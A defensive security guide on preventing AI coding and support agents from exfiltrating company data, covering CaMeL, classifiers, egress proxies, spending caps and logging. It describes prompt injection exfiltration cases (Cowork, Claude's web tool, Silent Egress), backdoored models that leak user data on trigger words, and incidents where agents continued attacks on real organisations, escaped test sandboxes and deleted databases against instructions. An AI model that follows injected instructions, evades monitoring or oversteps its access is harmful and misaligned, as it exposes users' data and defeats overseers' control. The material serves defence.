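Banning a combination of powers also blocks harmless uses. A finer approach is to label each piece of data with its source and control where it may go. Supabase recommends one such design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), to companies that run the whole system themselves, including the language model.

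CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks the company's rules before each tool call.

Suppose a support worker asks for a ticket summary to be sent to an account manager. The program fetches the ticket, summarises it and sends the result. Malicious instructions in the ticket could distort the summary, but they could not add a step that reads the customer table, because the model that wrote the program never received the ticket. If the task also used customer records, the software could label them as internal and block them from a reply to the customer.

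CaMeL's designers, at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tested it in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. In return, the software guarantees that the agent follows the data rules. The protection this gives depends on how good the rules are, and someone at the company has to write and maintain them.

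The design suits support work better than debugging. A debugging agent decides what to do next after reading an error message, so it is hard to write the whole program in advance.

TrendAI recommends a simpler version in which one agent reads and another writes, each with its own credentials. The reading agent can pass on only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3. Each priority carries about 1.6 bits of information, so an attacker who could see the priorities would need at least 81 tickets to extract one 128-bit key. Ordinary software should fill in the ticket number, since an agent could hide data in a number it was free to choose.

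A small exception can defeat a rule that limits which web addresses an agent may open. Willison describes such a rule in Claude's web tool, which allowed only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. The rule was meant to stop an agent from putting private data in an address it wrote itself. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. He used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then removed the exception.

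### Checking each action before it runs

A company can also have a person or an automated system review each action the agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with a classifier, a separate model that blocks actions it judges dangerous. People approved 97 per cent of permission requests in normal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

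In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request in the middle of a coding session. They refused 13.6 per cent of these requests, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own company's data. Even so, the decline supports the example company's decision to ask for approval only a couple of times a week.

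Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on deliberately difficult attacks, including attempts to exfiltrate data. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on the part of the test set hidden from Anthropic, so the gain was not limited to examples the company had seen.

The classifier also stopped a mistake inside Anthropic that could have caused a leak without any attacker. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, but a user can bypass it by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

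### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published attack success rates for 2026 range from zero to about 80 per cent, depending on the model, the task and how hard the attacker tried. VentureBeat reported figures from the February system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each, in which a successful attack would have caused serious harm such as leaking sensitive data.

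A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, gives his success rate as 80 per cent. That rate is based on very few runs, and Crosley reports the counts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

| Agent | Conditions | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
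| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0 in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's latest models in July | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average | Anthropic |
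| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's Codex, automatic review | 5.83% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's Codex, full access | 19.03% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode, attack designed for it | 3 of 5 runs; two variants, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 | Crosley |

Trajectory Labs' zero and Rehberger's 80 per cent are compatible because Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, while Rehberger worked on the current product until he found an attack that succeeded. The zero offers some reassurance to a company that expects only general-purpose attacks, but one with valuable data should expect someone to keep trying against the current product, as Rehberger did.

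Trajectory Labs' test also shows little about how much auto mode adds, because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attempt with their permission checks off. If the 0.09 per cent is an average over the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Because Anthropic commissioned the comparison, the tests behind the figures for a competitor's product should be repeated independently.

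An attacker can file more than one ticket, so the success rate over repeated attempts matters. Against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, it rose from 17.8 per cent on one attempt to 78.6 per cent within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, success would be almost certain well before the 200th. The 78.6 per cent figure therefore suggests that some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them, so an attacker would do better to change the wording.

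In its passport test, TrendAI tried 200 texts, with many different wordings, on each of 13 models. Most of the major vendors it tested had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. TrendAI presents this as evidence of how widespread the weakness is, not as a ranking of models, and the result does not support an estimate of the average success rate.

Newer models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. The July figures are out of date for companies that have upgraded, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card, which has its own section on prompt injection. A company should look for results on the exact model it runs, with the same kind of tools, and check how many attempts the attacker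 had.

### When someone has tampered with the model

Injection tests assume that no one has tampered with the model. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied the case where an attacker has retrained the model to steal data. They trained three small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to each react to ordinary words from a particular field, such as medical care. When a question contained those words, the model looked up the user's stored details and hid them in what appeared to be a search request.

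The models attempted this in more than 94 per cent of cases where the trigger words appeared. Models with triggers of two or more words did so on at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary questions. Scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent, so a company trying out such a model would probably notice nothing wrong.

Zhang and Pei also tested two standard filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on the text returned by searches. About 99 per cent of replies from the attacker's server passed when they contained only useful information. When the replies contained open instructions to collect more details from the user, 40 per cent passed NeMo Guardrails and 27 per cent passed LLM Guard. When subtle hints replaced those instructions, the rates rose to 87 and 81 per cent.

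The filters missed the leak because they checked incoming content, and the stolen data was in an outgoing request. The study therefore doesn't show how well they would work on outbound requests, but it does show that separating untrusted text is not enough if the model is compromised. Meta's rule would allow an agent with private data and an outbound channel to run unsupervised if it read only trusted text, but a tampered model can start a leak without reading any hostile text.

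The study used invented user profiles, not a production database, but a tampered model could misuse a database tool in a similar way. The risk is greatest for companies that download retrained models from public sites. Zhang and Pei recommend checking where a model came from, separating tools that read private data from tools that use the network, and inspecting outbound requests, but they did not test these measures.

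### Written rules and the model's own restraint

The easiest defence is to tell the agent what not to do. Agents usually follow such rules, but the exceptions can be serious. The agents that deleted databases at PocketOS and on Replit had both received instructions that should have stopped them. Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 in a sales system under a written rule never to follow instructions found in customer records. One record contained a planted instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the model ran the query.

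Supabase tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to obey commands in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also tried classifiers. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

A model may also stop because it recognises that an action would do real harm. Anthropic's three accidental attacks on real organisations provide some evidence, because the company had recorded the models' reasoning. All the models had been told they were in a simulation, so the relevant evidence is how each responded to signs that this was false.

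Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Before publishing its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Its evidence was that it did not recognise the organisations that certified the websites' identities, and that the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were real, but the model never reconsidered.

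The newest of the three, an internal research model, noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and two had only one run each. The research model also stopped only after breaking in, which would be too late if a query had already returned customer records.

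The test instructions set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clear rules are therefore worth writing, even though agents sometimes break them.

### How far to rely on these defences

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues for putting fixed technical controls first and treating the model's restraint as an extra layer. He still sees value in that restraint, which is most useful against ordinary mistakes, where nobody is trying to defeat it. A model that pauses before uploading a customer file to a public site can prevent a leak that the company's permissions would have allowed. Fewer attempts also mean fewer alarms for people to investigate.

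Depending on the agent's restraint is risky because an attacker can choose the text it reads and try again. Even a rare failure can do serious harm. If the example company's agent proposed 20 dangerous actions a year and a classifier caught 89 per cent of them, about two would still go ahead, and one could be enough to leak the customer table. An intruder's own agent would bypass the classifier and the written rules.

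These defences are also harder to verify than permissions. An administrator can check definitively whether an account has access to the customer table, but an agent that has refused a hundred export attempts may still comply with the next one. A model update may also change the agent's behaviour even if the company's settings stay the same. The company should repeat its injection tests after each update, using invented records in an isolated copy of the system.

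The example company separates its fault and coding sessions, uses the classifier in both, and gives the agent a short written rule that customer data stays inside the company's systems and that the agent must stop and ask if an upload fails. The rule includes the instruction to stop and ask because an agent told only that one destination is forbidden may look for another. The company doesn't widen the agent's database access as a reward for months of good behaviour.

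## Restricting where the agent can send data and how much

Outbound rules apply regardless of the agent's goal, so they still work when the model fails to refuse a harmful action. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case, specifically egress filtering that blocks the upload and file permissions that stop the agent from reading the credentials.

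A company should build its egress filtering by first refusing every outbound connection, then routing traffic through a proxy, permitting named destinations, restricting DNS lookups, and finally applying the same rules to the database server.

### Default refusal and a proxy

A firewall that refuses all connections by default blocks even file-sharing sites the company doesn't know about, which a list of forbidden destinations would miss. Default refusal doesn't have to slow developers down. Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, denies network access by default and limits where the agent can write files. When Anthropic introduced it, permission requests fell by 84 per cent because the agent could work freely inside those limits.

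The agent must not be able to change the rules that restrict it. An agent with administrator rights on a laptop can probably switch off a firewall running on that laptop. The example company therefore runs its agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and enforces the rules outside that virtual machine. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI put two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines. It also added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary.

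The firewall lets the agent connect to internal systems such as the replica, and to a proxy, a program that makes outside connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy checks each requested destination against an allowlist. Different layers have different information to work with:

| Layer | What it sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Network address and amount of data | Which service the agent is using, if several share the address |
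| Name server | The domain the agent looks up | Whether the agent connects, and what it sends |
| Proxy without decryption | Domain and amount of data | Which account receives the data, and what the data is |
| Proxy with decryption | The full request, including the account key and any uploaded file | What is inside a file that the agent encrypted before sending |

Filtering by IP address suits a fixed destination such as the replica. It works badly for large cloud services because their addresses change and each change can block legitimate work, as Data Center Knowledge's *Multi-Tenant and Cross-Tenant Threats in Google Cloud and Beyond* points out. Filtering by domain avoids that problem, but the entries need to be narrow. Some hosting services give every customer a site under one shared domain, so allowing the whole domain would also let the agent send data to strangers' sites.

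The company can make its list of allowed destinations by recording the agent's traffic for two weeks and asking a developer to justify each destination. It should do this while the agent has access only to made-up data, because recording traffic does not block it.

Software packages need special care because a coding agent downloads them constantly. Many companies run a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public sites so that the agent doesn't have to contact them. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents reached the internet through a package mirror they were permitted to use. The mirror therefore needs its own outbound rules that let it contact only the sites it copies from. The agent's account on the mirror should be able to download packages but not upload.

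### What it costs to decrypt traffic

Almost all web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the name of the site but not the request. To read the request, the proxy has to present its own certificate to the agent's machine in place of the site's, decrypt the request, check it, and encrypt it again for the real destination. This works only if the company has configured the machine to trust the proxy's certificates.

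Inspection adds some delay and processing, and a few programs stop working because they refuse any certificate except the one they expect. Someone has to diagnose each failure and decide whether to exempt the program. The bigger drawback is that the proxy handles every password and token in readable form, so an intruder who took it over could collect them all. If people share the proxy with agents, whoever runs it can also see their private browsing.

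A badly built proxy can be the weakest part of the system. Anthropic found that the established sandbox and virtual-machine software in its products held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. A company should buy or reuse a widely tested proxy if it can.

A proxy can reduce overhead by decrypting traffic only where necessary. If outsiders can hold accounts at a permitted service and upload files there, the proxy must decrypt requests to identify which account each one uses. For a documentation site that accepts no uploads, checking the domain is usually enough.

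### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a domain, it looks up the domain's network address through a name server. The name server may forward the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. The lookup can therefore carry a little information out of the company even if the firewall would block the connection that normally follows.

Sandboxes sometimes leave this channel open. In March, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that an AWS sandbox for agents' code allowed public DNS lookups, although AWS had advertised it as having no external access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, AWS considered this intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of issuing a fix. BeyondTrust added on 22 April that AWS had since closed the route. Companies using other sandboxes should ask whether "isolated" means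 that these lookups are blocked too.

An agent that reaches the web through a proxy doesn't need to look up outside names, because the proxy does it. The example company gives its agent a name server that resolves only internal names, and its firewall blocks all other name servers, including those that accept lookups over HTTPS. The proxy must check the allowlist before it looks up a name. Otherwise, it would send the lookup out even for a request it then refused.

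### The database server and MCP servers

A database server rarely needs internet access. The example company's server needs to reach its replica, the backup storage and a monitoring service, so its outbound rules allow only those connections. Without these rules, an agent that could make the server export data would bypass every restriction on the agent's own machine.

MCP servers need the same restrictions because they often run outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine in Cowork, its agent for office work, partly because some have to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. It treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. The example company runs its MCP server on a separate machine that can connect only to the replica and the agent.

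### Why permitting a domain was not enough in Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. It ran the agent's code in a virtual machine that could reach only a short list of domains. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that data could leave through one of those domains.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents to analyze and also uploaded a document containing hidden instructions. The agent followed those instructions and uploaded a loan estimate, which included part of a social security number, to Anthropic's file service. Anthropic's domain was on the list of allowed domains because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic to work. The hidden instructions had supplied an outsider's account key, so the file went to the outsider's account. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything.

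The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor got the larger Opus 4.5 to send out customer records in the same way. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers, so it has a reason to publicise such findings, but Anthropic later confirmed how the leak worked.

Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. *Claude Pirate*, his account on Embrace The Red, gives a limit of 30 MB per file but says an attacker could send several files. The example company's 2 GB customer table would fit in 67 files of that size. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. Rehberger proposed restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's own account.

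Anthropic's eventual fix, which it described in May 2026, was similar. A proxy in the virtual machine now decrypts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, rejecting any other key. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the agent. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

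Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations but now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain lets the agent use every function the domain offers, including uploads to other people's accounts. For each entry, a reviewer should therefore ask what data a stranger with an account on that domain could receive from the agent.

The fix covered only traffic to Anthropic. Pluto Security examined Cowork's virtual machine and found that the proxy decrypted this traffic but let traffic to other permitted sites through unread. The session token therefore cannot stop the agent from sending data to an outsider's account at one of those sites.

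Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers, although tasks that some subscribers started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 continue to run on those computers. The guidance does not mention the token check, so a company that depends on it should ask Anthropic whether it applies to cloud sessions. It does warn that Cowork's network settings don't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or MCP servers. An administrator who sets a strict allowlist could easily assume that it covers all three.

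### Binding traffic to the company's own accounts

Several suppliers now let a company apply a similar check to all its traffic. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a version for Enterprise customers and for organisations that use its developer console. The company's proxy adds a header (a line of information attached to a web request) that lists the organisations whose accounts it permits. Anthropic then refuses any request made with another organisation's login or API key. This would probably have stopped the upload in PromptArmor's demonstration if the request had passed through such a proxy.

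The company has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. The proxy must also replace any existing header of the same name, or the agent could supply its own list. Anthropic warns in its instructions for government customers that requests that bypass the proxy carry no header and are therefore unrestricted, so the header is reliable only if outbound connections are refused by default.

OpenAI offers a similar header that limits ChatGPT users to approved workspaces. OpenAI describes a check at login, so a company should test whether the header also blocks an API key from another account. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists GitHub, ChatGPT and Claude as supported services.

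A check on logins leaves a gap because, as Data Center Knowledge points out, an employee or a program can log in to the company's own account and then write to a resource that belongs to someone else. Its example is Google's cloud, but Google Cloud says its header checks which organisation owns the resource, which should close the gap for the services the header covers. A company needs to know which check each supplier makes, and the receiving account matters more than the sending one because that is where the data ends up.

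Binding does not stop the agent from publishing data through the company's own account. If the example company's agent put customer screenshots in one of the company's public repositories, the request would pass every account check. The company therefore does not allow public repositories in the organisation its agent uses.

### Cloud rules for storage

Binding matters most for storage. The example company has to permit S3, and its existing organisation-wide rule stops only its own roles from using outsiders' buckets, so an agent that received an outsider's key in hostile text, as in the Cowork case, could still use that key to upload data to the outsider's bucket.

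A company can close this gap by connecting its private network to S3 through an endpoint, a private entry point to the service, and attaching a policy to that endpoint. AWS's example policy permits a request only if both the account making it and the bucket receiving it belong to the company's organisation. This blocks requests that use an outsider's key or send data to an outsider's bucket. The policy governs only traffic that passes through the endpoint, so the firewall has to block every other path to S3.

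If the company exchanges files with a partner, it needs an exception, and AWS recommends naming both the partner's bucket and the partner's account number in it. Bucket names can be reused, so without the account number, a stranger could receive the files by creating a bucket with the same name after the partner deleted its own.

The endpoint cannot check files that an AWS service writes on the agent's behalf. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* gives the example of Athena, a query service that can write its results to anyone's bucket. The company therefore needs the rule on its roles to cover Athena, as well as the rule on its network to cover keys that belong to outsiders.

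AWS also lets a company reject requests that use its credentials from an unexpected network, according to AWS's summary of these rules. This helps stop an intruder who has copied the agent's cloud token from using it on a machine with no outbound rules.

Google's equivalent is a perimeter around chosen projects and services. According to Google Cloud, a copy between two storage buckets fails if only one is inside the perimeter, which also controls traffic between Google's own services. A trial mode records what the rules would have blocked, so a company can find affected legitimate transfers before enforcing the rules. Google Cloud now also supports perimeter rules for an individual agent's identity.

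The VPC Service Controls perimeter does not block access to other companies' services on the internet. Some Google services don't support it, and it gives only partial control over metadata such as bucket names. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter* says that firewall and name-lookup settings are necessary for it to work effectively. If a company set up a perimeter but left its agent with open internet access, the agent could still send data to the many destinations the perimeter doesn't cover.

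### The Silent Egress study and content inspection

A proxy that decrypts traffic can also search each request for customer records or keys. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) compared this with other defences in *Silent Egress*. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put a secret directly in the model's input. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the secret to a server set up to collect it.

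The hidden instructions appeared in one of four parts of the page, and the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect. The instructions were to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, and the agent contacted the collecting server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 per cent. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the user's summary gave no sign of the attack. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the hidden instructions were clearly the cause.

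The team then tried several defences, with 30 runs each, on the version of the attack that had worked every time.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the collecting server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 67% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Both | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 0% |
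| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% |

The agent tried to send the secret in every run, and the allowlist blocked it every time. The result is sound but unsurprising, because the team had chosen a domain that no sensible list would include. The test doesn't cover sending data to an outsider's account at a permitted service, which was the problem in Cowork. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can also send data through legitimate sites they have compromised.

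The zeros for the two content filters are harder to interpret. These filters check a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100 per cent to 23 per cent with the word filter and to none with the filter for random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when monitoring is active, but it would have to know about the filter to do that. Something else may have differed between the runs, so the results are weak evidence that content filters work.

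The study also doesn't report how often the filters would block legitimate requests. A filter that blocks every request to a web address containing "token" or "auth" would interrupt a lot of ordinary software work.

The main weakness of inspecting requests one at a time is that an agent can split a secret across several of them. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7 per cent of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, but in only 26.3 per cent when it sent the secret in pieces. The pieces were only a few characters long and could pass for routine technical data. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. At least one request arrived in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 for whole secrets, and the results do not show how often all four pieces arrived.

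These percentages need some caution. For split secrets, the study reports a lower figure for the first three requests together (15.8 per cent) than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition because the first three include the first. It is still plausible that splitting a secret makes it harder to detect, since a filter that looks for a complete key won't recognise a quarter of one.

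Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker. The model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in its context. Larger models may refuse more often, so 88 per cent is a poor estimate for a current commercial agent. The team also did not test exfiltration through DNS lookups.

Content inspection can still catch plain mistakes, such as an agent attaching an unencrypted customer file to a request. For deliberate attackers, Lan and colleagues recommend looking at a session's requests together and limiting their rate. A running total of the data sent counts files even if they are split into pieces or the proxy cannot read them.

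### Caps on speed and volume

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic has protected its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large, so a low enough limit should make it very difficult to copy them out before somebody notices. At the time, Anthropic called the controls preliminary and experimental, and described limits that low as a goal it had not yet reached. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

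To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. A smaller company would probably benefit from finding this out too, even if it later set a high cap.

The comparison with a database is imperfect, because a thief with 2 per cent of a model's weights probably cannot run the model, while the right 2 per cent of the example company's backup contains the whole customer table.

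The example company considers two caps, a speed limit of 10 Mbit/s and a daily total of 1 GB. The times below assume that the agent sends nothing else. The last two rows take their data sizes from the card-record theft and the keys exposed at Hugging Face, assuming the whole list of keys is 10 kilobytes.

| Data | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 100 days |
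| Customer table | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 2 days |
| 600,000 card records | 120 MB | 1 second | 96 seconds | Within the first day's allowance |
| 136 keys | 10 KB | Under a second | Under a second | Within the first day's allowance |

A speed limit alone gives little protection over a day. At 10 Mbit/s, an agent can send 108 GB in 24 hours, which is more than the whole backup. With only a 1 GB daily cap, the agent could send that gigabyte in eight seconds at 1 Gbit/s. With both limits, sending it takes about 13 minutes, and then the cap stops the traffic.

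The company should apply the cap to the last 24 hours, not to each calendar day. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can send 1 GB just before and another 1 GB just after, which is enough for the customer table. The company should also cap the total for all its agents together, because 100 agents with 1 GB each could send the entire backup in a day.

The cap has to allow ordinary work. A coding agent may send more than its developer expects, because each request to the model can include the conversation so far. If the agent makes 1,000 requests a day averaging 500 KB each, it sends 500 MB a day. A single cap high enough for this traffic would be far too high for a documentation site, so the example company splits its 1 GB cap among destinations.

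| Session | Outside destination | Check on each request | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and coding | Model provider | Company's own organisation only | 750 MB |
| Coding | Code-hosting service | Company's private repositories only | 200 MB |
| Coding | Package mirror | Downloads only | 20 MB |
| Coding | Named documentation sites | Downloads only, with a limit on the length of each web address | 30 MB |

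The caps apply only to data the agent sends, so it can still download large packages. Web addresses have a length limit because the agent could put data in the address of a page it requests. The proxy counts traffic to the package mirror, even though the mirror is inside the company, in case data can again leave through it. Large approved exports run under a different account, so nobody has to raise the agent's cap for them.

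The account check matters most at the model provider, which gets 750 MB of the daily allowance. If that check failed, the agent could send all 750 MB to an outsider's account there. The other three destinations together can receive only 250 MB a day, or an eighth of the customer table, and this is the limit on what could leak while the check works.

A cap delays the loss of data, which is useful only if someone responds during the delay. Suppose the account checks fail and an agent finds a forgotten backup at six on a Friday evening, and nobody looks at the alerts until nine on Monday morning. With only the speed limit in place, the agent could send the whole backup in those 63 hours. With the daily cap as well, it could send 3 GB, which is only 3 per cent of the backup but could include every customer.

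A lower cap would reduce the loss without preventing it. At 50 MB a day, the agent could send 150 MB over the same weekend, which is 7.5 per cent of the customer table, or the records of about 300,000 people. The company would probably still have to notify a regulator. Caps protect the full backup well and the customer table only partly. They do almost nothing to protect keys and passwords, and they have no effect on shared snapshots, which never pass through the proxy.

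## Recording and detecting bulk reads and transfers

A cap on outbound data gives a company time to respond to a theft, but only if somebody knows the theft is happening. In 2026, defenders often found out late or from someone else. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest of which had been in the transcripts since April.

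### What defenders noticed in 2026

OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections, inside the research network. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced the sweep to a hacking test in which agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package server only after the agents' activity took it offline a week later. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

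Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came six days later and concerned separate activity inside its network. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside its network. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37, more than five hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

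Hugging Face detected its intrusion without outside help. It credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The company was more critical in its later timeline. According to noze, several tools produced signals, but nobody raised their severity or put them together during the attack. The pseudonymous blogger knightmare (2026) adds in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* that the signals did not reach the on-call engineer as they should have. These accounts are compatible if the combined alert came late. The agents entered on a Saturday and stayed until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

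The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded faster. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. The general-purpose monitoring raised the alert only because an agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

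### What each record can prove

A company needs several kinds of records because each covers only part of a theft. The defaults below are for PostgreSQL and AWS, and a company should check them against the versions it uses.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves out | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database statements | Which account read which tables, and when | Where the rows went afterwards | No |
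| Reads of stored files | Which identity fetched which backup, and how many bytes | What it did with the file | No |
| Control-plane requests | Who copied, exported or shared a snapshot, and with which account | What the other account did next | Yes, for 90 days |
| Network flows | How much data went from one address to another | What the data was, and whose account received it | No |
| Proxy requests | Which site received a request and, with decryption, which account | The contents of files that the agent encrypted first | Depends on the proxy |
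| Agent's transcript | The request, the text the agent read, and its tool calls | What a script did after the agent started it | Usually, but often only on the developer's machine |

PostgreSQL does not record statements by default, and one of its logging options records only statements that change something. An administrator who chose that option would have a full record of deletions but no record of a dump. Recording reads requires either the option that covers all statements or pgAudit, an add-on that can record reads of chosen tables. pgAudit can also record the number of rows, which helps distinguish a lookup from a bulk read, but that option is off by default. The row count is available only after the statement finishes, so it can't give early warning.

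Recording every statement takes a lot of storage. If the example company's product runs 500 statements a second and each log entry takes up 1 KB, the log grows by 43 GB a day. The agent might run 1,000 statements a day, which would add only about 1 MB. The company therefore records all statements from agents, people and the backup job. For the product's own account, it records only connections and raises an alarm if one comes from anywhere except the product's servers.

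PostgreSQL records refused queries by default. At the example company, the agent has no rights on the customer table, so an attempt to read it leaves an error in the log even if statement logging is off.

CloudTrail records reads of individual stored files only if the company turns this logging on. A backup bucket has few legitimate reads, so the extra logging costs little. If a KMS key protects a file, CloudTrail normally records the decryption as a control-plane request, even without this logging. The example company encrypts its dumps before uploading them, so a download may involve no KMS request, and the company has to turn on file logging to record it.

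Recorded content may be unreadable at first. The agents at Hugging Face compressed and encrypted what they sent. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and that investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. Companies should keep the raw records, because investigators could not have recovered the remaining secrets from the results of the first search alone.

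### The agent's own transcript

A transcript is the best evidence of why an agent acted. If it includes a support ticket with hidden instructions, followed by a query nobody asked for, an investigator can identify a prompt injection that they could not identify from the database log alone.

A victim rarely has the transcript of an intruder's agent. Hugging Face got one because, while stopping the intrusion, it retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base. Schneier on Security quotes the company as saying that it matched these logs against records from its own platform. Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions in the resulting reconstruction. Without the outside logs, the company would have had only its own records, and the reconstruction would probably have been much less detailed.

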